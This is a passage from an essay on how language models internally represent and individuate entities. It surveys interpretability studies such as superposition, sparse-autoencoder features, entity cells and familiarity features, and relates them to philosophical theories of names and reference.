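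*Living a discrete life in a continuous world* (Boleda, Padó and colleagues, 2017) calls these two abilities *categorising* and *individuating*. Networks that represent things by vectors are good at categorising, because similar things get similar vectors, and tend to be bad at individuating for the same reason. Symbolic programs, which give each object its own label, have the opposite strengths.

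The researchers modelled their test on an everyday situation. Adam tells Barbara which of the mugs on his office desk he has just bought and which one he likes. Later, in the kitchen, he asks her to fetch the one he bought and likes. She has to recognise the mugs by sight and remember what he told her about each.

In each round of the test, a network sees six photographs, three from each of two categories, such as mugs and chairs. Each photograph appears twice, each time with a different verb. One mug might come with "buy" and "steal", the second with "buy" and "store", and the third with "steal" and "store". The chairs follow the same pattern. The network doesn't get the category names at this stage. It then has to find, say, the mug that someone bought and stole. One of the chairs has the same two verbs, and each of the other mugs has one of them. Random guessing succeeds 17% of the time.

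The researchers' own network, DIRE, keeps an "entity library", a growing list of vectors. It combines each photograph and its verb into a vector u and compares u with every vector in the library. From the best match, it computes a probability p that it has met this entity before. It then divides u among the records:

share for existing record j = p × softmax(similarities)ⱼ

share for a new record = 1 − p

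Softmax turns the similarities into positive weights that sum to 1. If the library contains two mugs, with similarities of 3 and 1 to the new vector, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If p is 0.9, DIRE adds 79% of u to the first mug's record and 11% to the second's, and starts a new record with the remaining 10%.

DIRE chose the right photograph 64% to 65% of the time, compared with 27% to 28% for standard networks without such a memory. An existing design, which stores every exposure separately and combines them only when it is asked a question, reached 69%. DIRE chose a photograph from the wrong category in only 8% of cases. But it created a new record for nearly every exposure and so rarely merged them as it was designed to, which makes its score poor evidence that it had learned to keep one record per mug.

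The test also avoids the hardest case, two entities with the same properties. Every question fits exactly one photograph, and an entity always appears in the same photograph. Two mugs that looked identical and came with the same verb would produce the same u, so DIRE could not distinguish them from one mug presented twice. It would need information other than the mug's properties, such as when or where it appeared.

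### Characters without a description

A network can also keep entities apart while recording almost nothing about them. In *What do Entity-Centric Models Learn?*, Aina, Silberer and colleagues (2019) trained networks on dialogue from the television series *Friends*. For each mention of a person, such as "I", "she" or "the woman", the network had to choose the character from a fixed list. Two of the networks had a memory with one vector per character. On a measure that gives every character equal weight, these two scored 49.6 and 52.5, compared with 34.4 for a similar network without the memory. The improvement came from minor characters, since all three networks did about equally well on the main ones.

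The memory vectors described the characters poorly, if at all. The researchers tested them with sentences such as "This person is the brother of Monica Geller", which fits only Ross. The two networks identified the right character in 2.2% and 1.3% of cases, compared with 1.5% for random guessing. In a simpler test, the researchers compared each character's vector with words for men and women. The networks scored 0.55 and 0.61, against 0.50 for the random baseline, even though gender is useful for working out who "she" is.

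Much of the improvement came instead from first-person mentions, which made up 44% of the data. The networks used the same vector for a character as speaker and as referent, so they could learn that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. This rule works for any character whose vector differs from everyone else's, and the vectors differed from the start because the researchers had initialised them at random.

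The researchers measured similarity and didn't train a probe, which might have found more information about gender. The networks were also small and specialised, and they were given the list of characters and the identity of each speaker. A large language model encodes far more about a famous name, as the Eiffel Tower experiments showed. Still, the vector for a minor character works much like a name in Mill's theory, and the result is a counterexample to the idea that a system needs a description of an entity to track it.

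### Sixteen sentences in one small network

Even when a network does contain facts, it may not store them one by one. In a well-known 1990 argument about this, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon observed that ordinary thinking about the mind treats beliefs as separate items. They called this assumption *propositional modularity*: beliefs are distinct states, each has a content, and each can cause other beliefs and behaviour. For example, a detective may conclude that the butler did it because she believes the train is out of service, without using her belief that the hotel is closed, which would have supported the same conclusion. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, gives the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten that he unplugged the phone, and may have forgotten nothing else.

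They then trained a network that seems to have no such states. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and it judged whether each of 16 sentences was true. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". Eight inputs encoded the animal and the other eight encoded the property. They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

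If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 16 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 68 connection weights, plus five numbers that set the starting levels of the hidden and output units. The network uses these 73 numbers to make all 16 judgements, and none of them is used only for "Dogs have fur". It also judged new sentences correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales", so it had done more than memorise a list.

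The philosophers trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a diagram with one node per fact, adding this fact would take one new node and a few links, and change nothing else. The two networks instead differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the fact about fish eggs. They concluded that no separate part of such a network is the belief that dogs have fur, and that it makes no sense to ask whether this belief or another one produced a given answer. If human memory works the same way, they argued, then beliefs as people ordinarily understand them don't exist.

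Egan replies that a state can be spread out and still be a cause. The gene for sickle cell anaemia has a distinct effect on the body, although its chemical structure may have no special place in biochemistry. Egan also mentions a small network by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel in which a single fact can be added or deleted even though the network stores it in a distributed way. The comparison between the two networks is also weak because the philosophers trained the second network separately, so some of the differences may come from the training process rather than from the fact about fish eggs. ROME avoids this problem by editing a model that is already trained, though its edits often have side effects on other facts.

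The small network is a counterexample to the general claim that a neural network's record of an entity consists of separately stored facts, which the network can gain, lose or use one at a time. It does satisfy the weaker claim that the facts can be recovered from the network's state as a whole, because anyone can recover all 16 judgements by running it. The cluster theory, a form of descriptivism, needs only the weaker claim, since a speaker's brain could determine which properties count, and how much, without having a separate part for each one.

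The argument is also mainly about weights, which persist, whereas most experiments on entities examine activation vectors. Ramsey and his co-authors considered whether the belief that dogs have fur might be the pattern of activity that the sentence "Dogs have fur" produces in the four hidden units. They rejected this because the pattern exists only while the network processes the sentence, and a person can believe something for years without thinking about it. That is a good objection to treating activation vectors as standing beliefs, but a vector might still contain separate facts while it lasts. They also conceded that their argument would be seriously weakened if someone discovered a hidden system of separate encodings.

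### Three directions in a plane

A hidden system of this kind could be hard to see because of *superposition*, in which vectors hold more features than they have numbers. If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, a vector with n numbers could hold only n features. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the possible number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these directions causes *interference*, in which one feature affects the readings of others.

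A plane has room for two directions at right angles. To fit three features into it, we can place them 120 degrees apart:

bought = (1, 0)

stolen = (−1/2, √3/2)

stored = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Reading a feature from a vector means multiplying each number in the vector by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. The same calculation on two different directions gives −1/2, which is the interference between them.

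| Features present | Vector | Reading for "bought" | Reading for "stolen" | Reading for "stored" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bought | (1, 0) | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| bought, stolen | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the network can remove the interference by setting negative readings to zero, an operation called ReLU. When two are present, it still identifies the right features, but at half their strength. When all three are present, the vector is the same as for an object with none of these properties. In this example, the facts determine the vector, but different sets of facts can produce the same one.

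Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. They also calculated the share of a dimension that each feature gets. In the triangle, this is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, so the three features together use up the two dimensions.

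Their simplest networks had features that occur independently of each other, but facts about real things tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages from Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and the trained network gave them overlapping directions, so the presence of one helped it reconstruct the other. Interference can therefore be useful as well as harmful. If language models do the same with facts, then "in Paris" and "in France" might overlap because one is evidence for the other, and the two stored facts would not be clearly separate even though each had its own direction.

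### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

*Sparse autoencoders* are an attempt to undo superposition. They are small networks that researchers train on a model's activation vectors. An encoder turns a vector x into a long list of feature strengths, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from the list:

features = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

rebuilt x = W_dec·features + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function that helps keep most of the features at zero, and the columns of W_dec are the directions in the learned dictionary. This is close to the rule that would show that facts are enough to recover a vector, but the features may not correspond to facts, and the rebuilt vector may not be exact.

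*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on vectors from the model's middle layer. One feature in the largest dictionary became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic, the model's developer, reported that this feature responded to discussions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and that features for entities generally responded to pictures and descriptions as well as names. When the researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

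This looks like the kind of state the small network lacked, since it is separate from other features, has an apparent meaning and affects what the model writes. Newer evidence suggests that many features affect what a model writes. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for features that promote a coherent group of words, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". They switched off some of these features in Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and measured the effect on the word most closely tied to each one. In at least 88% of comparisons, the effect was larger than that of switching off a similarly strong feature that did not promote a coherent group of words.

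But the bridge feature represents an object, whereas a belief represents a claim that can be true or false, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should also interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes to whole propositions, such as the belief that it is hot outside. The aim would be to keep a running log of all the relevant attitudes in a system. A feature for the bridge could supply part of an entry in that log, but it wouldn't show what the model believes about the bridge.

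A sparse autoencoder can't show by itself whether the model represents the bridge by a description, as descriptivism holds. The dictionary gives the bridge its own entry instead of building it from "suspension bridge", "red" and "San Francisco", but that depends partly on the dictionary's size. A small dictionary may have one feature for several related things, and a larger one may *split* it into more specific features. A lesser-known bridge might therefore be represented as a combination of "bridge" and "Norway" in a dictionary of 1 million features and get its own entry in one of 34 million, although the model's vector would be the same in both cases.

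Feature labels are another weak point. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. The label comes from the examples with the highest activity, which may be unrepresentative. Liu and Deng found that only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models promote a coherent group of words. That share depends on their thresholds, and some of the other features may have different effects, such as changing where attention goes. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider it too fragile to match feature directions with beliefs or desires unless behaviour supports the match. A model calling itself a bridge when one feature is ten times too strong is only weak support for such a match.

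A list of features may also leave out how they relate to each other. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that encodes "rock", "paper" and "scissors" as a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" as opposite directions on a separate axis. A sparse autoencoder would return five directions without showing which belong together. Some features share dimensions only to save space, because they rarely occur together, but others may share them because the things they stand for are related, and separating those features would lose information.

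### Coordinates and other formats

Some properties vary by degree. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of many entities through Llama-2 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, saved the vectors at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude for places and dates for other entities. The probes worked, so a place's vector lies further along a certain direction if the place is further north, and an entity's vector lies further along another if its date is later. Two directions, one for latitude and one for longitude, can distinguish any number of places, whereas encoding location with yes-or-no features such as "in Paris" and "in Lyon" would require a separate feature for each city.

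Coordinates can serve as a description in Russell's sense, since only one tower stands at 48.86° north and 2.29° east. They would also distinguish the two white mugs, which can't be in the same place at the same time. The cluster theory would need only a small change, so that φᵢ(y) rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the candidate y gets closer to the encoded position.

It is less clear that coordinates settle which place a vector represents. Suppose the vector for a village church encodes a position 30 kilometres too far east, where a different church stands. It seems more natural to say that the model has the first church's location wrong, just as a dot for a known church can be in the wrong place on a map, than to say that the vector represents the second church, as a theory based on coordinates alone would imply. As with the Eiffel Tower, a researcher could change the encoded location and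 check whether the model's answers about the builder and age stay the same.

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that we shouldn't expect a model to have a single format. Some representations are *nominal*, meaning the relations between them don't mirror anything about the things they stand for, as with some ways of dividing text into tokens. Others are *analogue*, as when nearby places have nearby vectors. Analogue representations become *structural* only if the model computes with those relations. Attention makes this possible because it compares vectors directly. Older recurrent networks compress the text so far into one hidden vector and have no operation for comparing the vectors of earlier words.

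By this standard, a successful latitude probe shows analogue structure but doesn't show whether the model uses it. In the word-compression networks of Prieto and colleagues, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, although the networks never had to work out which month comes next. Neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages and with the same seasonal words, and this was enough to produce the circle. Some of the geographical order in a language model could have a similar origin, since nearby places often appear in the same texts.

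Mallory also accepts, after an exchange with the philosopher Corey Maley, that a system may have several representations of the same thing. If so, a complete list of what a vector represents might not be enough to recover the vector, because a different vector could represent exactly the same things. One vector could also combine several formats. For a mug, it might contain graded coordinates, features such as "white", and an arbitrary marker like the random vectors that distinguished the minor characters in *Friends*. Two mugs could then share every property the model had recorded and still have different vectors.

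## Barack Obama: internal markers of who is being mentioned

If a vector contains something besides the properties it records, that extra part might mark who the text is about. For Barack Obama, the marker would have to stay the same across "Barack Obama", "Obama" and common misspellings. It would also have to differ from the marker for Michelle Obama, even in a sentence that calls her "Obama" too. Language models do group mentions of the same entity and separate mentions of different entities, though not perfectly. It is harder to show that they use anything other than recalled facts to do this.

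### Several names for one entity, several entities for one name

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well models cope with the two ways in which names and their bearers fail to match up. One is *ambiguity*. In their data, "Oxford" stands for the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each. They score a name's ambiguity by its entropy:

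H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_N log p_N)

Here pᵢ is the share of the name's uses that refer to entity i. With natural logarithms, "Oxford" scores about 1.20. "Ohio", which refers to the state 198 times and the river 12 times, scores 0.22, and a name that refers to only one entity scores 0.

The other difficulty is *variability*, or how much the names for one entity differ. For each pair of names, the researchers count the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other and divide by the length of the longer name. "Emmy" and "Emmys" differ by one character out of five, which gives 0.2. "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby", two names for the same team, differ much more.

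The words that show which Obama is meant may come after the name, so the researchers gave the models each sentence twice in a row and took the vector at the name's last token in the second copy. They did this for about 165,000 sentences mentioning nearly 8,000 entities. They then averaged each entity's vectors to find its centre, and assigned every mention to the nearest centre.

Suppose that Barack Obama has ten mentions. Nine of them fall nearest his own centre, and so do three mentions of Michelle Obama. The *purity* of his cluster is the share that belongs to its most common entity, 9/12 = 0.75. The *inverse purity* is the share of his mentions that ended up there, 9/10 = 0.9. A combined score is high only if both are:

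F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity) = 0.82

Across the full range of difficulty, the five models (GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral) scored between 0.8 and 0.9 for ambiguous names and between 0.66 and 0.8 for variable ones, each at its best layer. Older word vectors, which give a name the same vector in every sentence, scored far lower. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at the start to 0.87 at layer 8. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at first and clearly separate by layer 8. For variable names, the score rose from 0.3 to 0.81 and then fell in later layers, perhaps because those layers are used to predict the next word.

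The information also fits in few dimensions. Vectors in this model have 4,096 numbers, but after the researchers compressed them to 20, the score was still 0.90, only 3% below the score for the full vectors. A high score for uncompressed vectors would mean little, because even random vectors score nearly perfectly in thousands of dimensions, where each one helps to form its own entity's centre and is close to nothing else. In 20 dimensions, random vectors score almost nothing. However, the compression method, linear discriminant analysis, uses the entity labels to choose the directions that best separate the groups. As with a probe, the result shows that identity can be read from the vectors, though it may be a small part of what they contain.

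Sakata and colleagues found two signs that this information affects what a model writes. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 when organisations were founded and where their headquarters are, using different names for each organisation. The most frequent answer accounted for 71% of answers when the names were similar and 39% when they were very different. This fits the idea that muddled vectors lead to inconsistent answers, but unusual names may also be rarer in the training data, which would make both the vectors and the answers worse. They also asked the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 whether X refers to, say, San Diego or San Francisco, replacing the letter X with a vector copied from a mention of one of them. With vectors from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its success correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well separated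 the entity was.

These results don't require a marker separate from the facts. Barack and Michelle Obama were born in different cities and held different positions, so vectors containing only facts would also form separate clusters. A better test would use entities for which the model has stored the same facts, such as two minor footballers of the same nationality, club and position. Sakata and colleagues acknowledge that the clustering method can also miss confusions, because a model that mixes up two people appears to make no errors if the data include only one of them.

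At the point where models look up facts, the name seems to matter more than the surrounding sentence. *SUIT* (2025), a paper on editing models, examined the keys that an MLP computes at the last token of a name, the same kind of key that ROME uses to find the Eiffel Tower's stored values. Changing the name within a sentence changed these keys more than changing the sentence around a name did. A lookup by entity needs keys that behave this way, but the keys could also be responding to the name's spelling.

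### Getting a name back from one vector

One tokenizer splits "Mandelbrot" into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", and researchers usually study the vector at the last token, "t". Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can write out the whole name from that vector alone. They insert the vector at the model's input, in place of an ordinary token's initial vector, along with a *task vector* that prompts the model to write the name. They train one task vector for each layer without changing the model's weights. A task vector is no larger than the vector for a single token, so it has little room to store names.

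The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names in a set of news texts exactly, mostly from vectors in the middle layers. In a control experiment, the researchers trained new task vectors to recover random sequences of three tokens from the last token, and the best model recovered only 9%. So a vector doesn't generally keep a record of the tokens before it. When the original sentence was available to copy from, the scores were 93% for names and 19% for random sequences. The 19% is surprisingly low, since the model only had to find a token and copy it with the two before it.

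How often a name occurs in the training data mattered more than how many tokens it has. For frequent names, one vector works almost as if the whole name were a single entry in the model's vocabulary, but for rare names the model has to look back at the text. The wrong outputs were often close in meaning to the right name, and some may have been acceptable, because writing "New York City" from a vector for "NYC" counted as wrong.

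The vector contains more than an unordered collection of tokens. When the researchers averaged the initial vectors of a name's tokens, Phi-2 recovered 51% of the names, but it sometimes lost the order of the tokens and wrote "YALIT" for "ITALY". It recovered 64% from a single middle-layer vector, even though that vector came from only the last token.

Another result bears more directly on whether identity and facts are separate. The researchers trained a linear map to "clean" the vectors so that the model could recover names from them more easily. They also used the method of Hernandez and colleagues to predict a landmark's country from its vector. Cleaning made names easier to recover but countries harder, and so did averaging over all the tokens of a name. Part of the information that helps the model write "Eiffel Tower" is therefore different from the information that links the tower to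 France.

That part may be no more than the spelling, which would make it a record of the name and not of the tower. The reverse is also possible for famous entities, since a model with enough facts about the 44th president of the United States could work out that the name to write is "Barack Obama". In one demonstration, the model did write a name that wasn't in the text. Given "The City of Lights iconic landmark", Phi-2 produced "Eiffel Tower" from the vector at "landmark" in its last layer. It can't have copied the spelling from the sentence. (*Before the Word* (2026) studies name information in states that descriptions produce.)

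### A neuron for Obama

A single neuron could in principle mark who is being mentioned. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", single neurons that each respond to one familiar person. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in language models and called the ones they found *entity cells*.

They ran each model on short prompts about an entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activity of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Some neurons are highly active on almost any text, so the researchers first expressed each neuron's activity a relative to its mean μ and standard deviation σ over 399 general prompts:

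z = (a − μ) / (σ + ε)

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. They then gave each neuron a *stability score* over the prompts about the entity:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

The score S is high when a neuron responds strongly and to a similar degree across prompts on different topics. If a neuron has z-values of 10 and 12 on two prompts, the mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 1, so S is 121. Another neuron with values of 4 and 20 has a higher mean, 12, but a standard deviation of 8, so S is 18. The second neuron may be responding to one of the topics rather than to Trump. The highest-scoring neuron in the model is the candidate entity cell.

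The researchers did this for 200 popular entities, mostly people, places and films. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5, although the method could have chosen neurons from any layer. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", ordinary words that are also titles. Obama's top neuron was number 10,941 in layer 2, and most misspellings and variants of his name led to the same one. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts.

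A neuron that responds to Obama may have no effect on what the model writes about him, so the researchers tested this by suppressing neurons. They multiplied a neuron's activity by a factor gradually lowered from 1 to −3. Suppressing the Obama neuron reduced recall of facts about Obama to 0.123, on a scale where 1 is normal recall and unfamiliar names set the baseline, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, suppression substantially reduced recall for the neuron's own entity without making the model break down in general.

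This is somewhat weaker evidence that the cells are necessary for recall than Yona and colleagues suggest. Multiplying a cell's value by 0 would remove its contribution, but multiplying it by −3 reverses that contribution and triples its strength. This could push the vector away from Obama even if the model normally has other ways to recognise him.

The injection test goes in the other direction. The researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to the average of many entities' vectors. They then changed the activity of a single cell at that token:

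new activity = m + α(v − m)

Here v is the cell's usual activity for Obama, m is its activity for the average entity, and α sets the strength. If m is 0.1 and v is 2.1, a strength of 1 gives the usual 2.1 and a strength of 16 gives 32.1. A response counted as correct if the model's top five predictions included the first token of a right answer.

With the real names in place, the model got 109 of 262 questions right by this standard. Injecting the correct cell recovered 63.3% of those 109 answers. The average vector alone recovered 1.8%, and so did injecting another entity's cell. This comparison is the best evidence for entity cells, because the wrong cell also changes the vector but recovers no more answers than the average vector alone. Using several of an entity's highest-ranked neurons instead of one raised the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42, out of 79.

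The result is less dramatic than it sounds because the experiment starts with an average-entity vector. This vector already indicates that some entity belongs at X, so the neuron only has to shift it towards a particular one. The researchers also tried strengths from 1 to 200 and kept the best one for each entity, which they admit may overstate how well the method works. At the higher strengths, the neuron is far more active than it would be in ordinary text.

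The pattern is also much clearer in Qwen2.5-7B than in other models. Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities after further training to follow instructions, but models from other developers gave mixed results. The table uses a stricter injection test. The answer had to be at least 30% as probable as with the real name, and clearly more probable than with no injection or with the wrong cell injected.

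| Model | Entities that passed suppression (of 200) | Of those, entities that passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

OLMo-7B did best of the four models from other developers, but suppressing a cell in it also affected the entity used for comparison. Across the four models, a variant of a name led to the same top neuron only 30% to 50% of the time. Even Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5, gave noisier results, and its candidate cell for Obama had only a weak effect.

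A model can't have a separate neuron for every entity it has read about. Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 MLP neurons in total (about 19,000 per layer), while English Wikipedia alone has several million articles. Yona and colleagues chose popular entities, for which a dedicated neuron would be most useful. The model presumably represents less popular ones with combinations of neurons, as superposition would allow, and the search was not designed to find those.

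### A label for a file, or a way into the facts

An entity cell looks a lot like the label on a mental file. It responds to one person under several names, before the model has recalled much about him, and the model's recall of facts about him seems to depend on it. Entity cells could also solve a problem in ROME's account of the Eiffel Tower, where the lookup key has to be specific to the tower before the lookup can return any facts. A layer 2 neuron that identifies the tower from its name could supply such a key.

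But some neurons correspond to more than one entity. In the researchers' list for Qwen2.5-7B, the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The researchers measured activity at the last word of each name, which is the same within each of these pairs. New York and New York City, whose names end in different words, have different top neurons, as do "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam", which are arguably two views of one man. These neurons may therefore respond to a word and its equivalents in other languages as much as to a particular thing. If so, the model must distinguish the city from the football club in some other way.

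Yona and colleagues interpret the cells as access points that steer the computation towards facts stored in many other places. On this view, Obama's cell helps the model retrieve facts about him rather than serving as a lasting label for him. Their tests can't distinguish these roles, because they score only answers to factual questions. A better test would suppress Obama's cell and give the model a story in which he meets Angela Merkel. If the cell only gives access to stored facts, the model should still tell the two people apart and follow what each does, as it would for two strangers. If the cell is the label itself, the model should start to lose track of Obama.

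Descriptivists could also reply that the fixed pattern a neuron adds to the vector for Obama could consist of directions such as "US president", "Democrat" and "Hawaii", so switching on the neuron would add a description. The control with the wrong neuron doesn't exclude this, since another entity's neuron would add that entity's description. Researchers could check by reading the facts directly from the pattern the neuron writes, then testing whether a vector built only from those facts works equally well in the injection test.

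There is one small experiment on changing a fact while keeping the person. Yona and colleagues searched for a vector that, when added at Obama's name, would change who the model says he is married to. The search penalised changes to six other facts, including his party, his vice president and the state he was born in. This is how a mental file should behave when one entry changes, but the penalty was designed to produce that behaviour, and they tried it only on Obama.

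### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

People often recognise a name without being able to say much about its bearer, like Kripke's speakers who know Feynman only as "a physicist or something". Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found something similar in language models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they report sparse-autoencoder features that respond to whether an entity is familiar to the model, regardless of which entity it is.

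They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the cases in between. For each feature, they calculated how much more often it was active on known entities than on unknown ones:

separation = share of known entities with the feature active − share of unknown entities with it active

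They calculated this separately for each of the four entity types and ranked each feature by its lowest result. A feature with separations of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would rank below one with 0.5 for all four types, because its lowest result is 0.1. They looked for unknown-entity features in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

The best features came from the middle layers. The known-entity feature was active on "LeBron James", the film "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity feature was active on an invented player, "Wilson Brown", and two invented titles, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". "Michael Joordan" also counted as unknown, whereas in Qwen2.5-7B most misspellings of Obama's name kept the same cell as the correct spelling. These two results come from different models and different names, so they don't yet show that a model can identify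 a person without recognising them.

These features mark whether the model knows of an entity, not which entity it is, since LeBron James and "12 Angry Men" share one. They also affect what the model writes. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and in one example it declined a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature only slightly reduced the number of refusals, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown.

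The features also influence how the model gathers facts. The attention heads that carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt attend more to the names of known entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for famous names, which would make it harder for the model to use the facts it had recalled.

However, the steering was strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the one already there. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits these two features to separate what steering can make the model do from what it does by itself. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, the model refused much less often, which suggests that the direction contributes to refusals even without steering.

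In 2025, researchers traced more of this process in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its chat format, features for being unable to answer are active by default. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features related to Jordan activate others for known entities and known answers, which suppress the default, and the model writes "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin does not suppress the default, so the model writes an apology and states that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random, sometimes chess. Switching on the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan, so there must be more to the process than this circuit.

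Sometimes recognizing a name causes the model to answer wrongly even without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the refusal even though the model didn't have the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused.

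Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured recognition and recall separately on the same people. The Bielik models, made for Polish, range from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka gave each model the names of 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones, and did the same for cities, writers and musicians. A probe separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly in every model, scoring 0.99 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Simpler measures, which needed no labelled examples, separated famous names from obscure real ones nearly as well, so made-up spellings alone don't explain the difference.

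Larger models recalled facts about the athletes more reliably. From the smallest model to the largest, all five sampled answers were correct for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. The judge was strict and counted some cut-off answers as wrong; a more lenient standard gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The models rarely declined to answer or expressed doubt, even when they lacked the facts. Their 2,520 answers about real and invented athletes included two refusals and one hedge.

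So a smaller model can recognise Lewandowski's name about as reliably as a larger one while getting much less right about him, which makes it unlikely that recognition depends on having many correct facts. The model may still rely on a vague description, since "a footballer" might be enough to make a name familiar. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) treats familiarity as a record of how often a model has encountered an entity. On that view, the signal should rise steadily with the entity's popularity, whether or not the model's facts about it are correct.

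The errors about Karpathy and Lewandowski are hard to detect from inside the model for the same reason. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that have little connection to the subject from those that draw on a strong but misleading association with it. The model produces the second kind through much the same internal process as a correct answer. On these cases, methods for detecting errors from a LLaMA model's internal states scored only 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Karpathy is known for work in the field that the ImageNet paper helped establish, so the wrong title comes from real knowledge about him. The model may well represent the right man and credit him with someone else's paper, as Kripke's speakers credit Gödel with Schmidt's proof.

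## Yuri Gagarin and "the first person in space": one referent, two expressions

Yuri Gagarin was the first person in space, so the name and the description have the same referent. If the name were short for the description, a model should be able to get from the description to the name as easily as from the name to the description, and to use what it knows about Gagarin given either expression. The cluster theory implies a weaker prediction, because "the first person in space" would be only one description among many. But if a model's record of Gagarin consisted of facts, the model should still be good at identifying him from a fact that is true of nobody else.

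### Wanting to meet Gagarin

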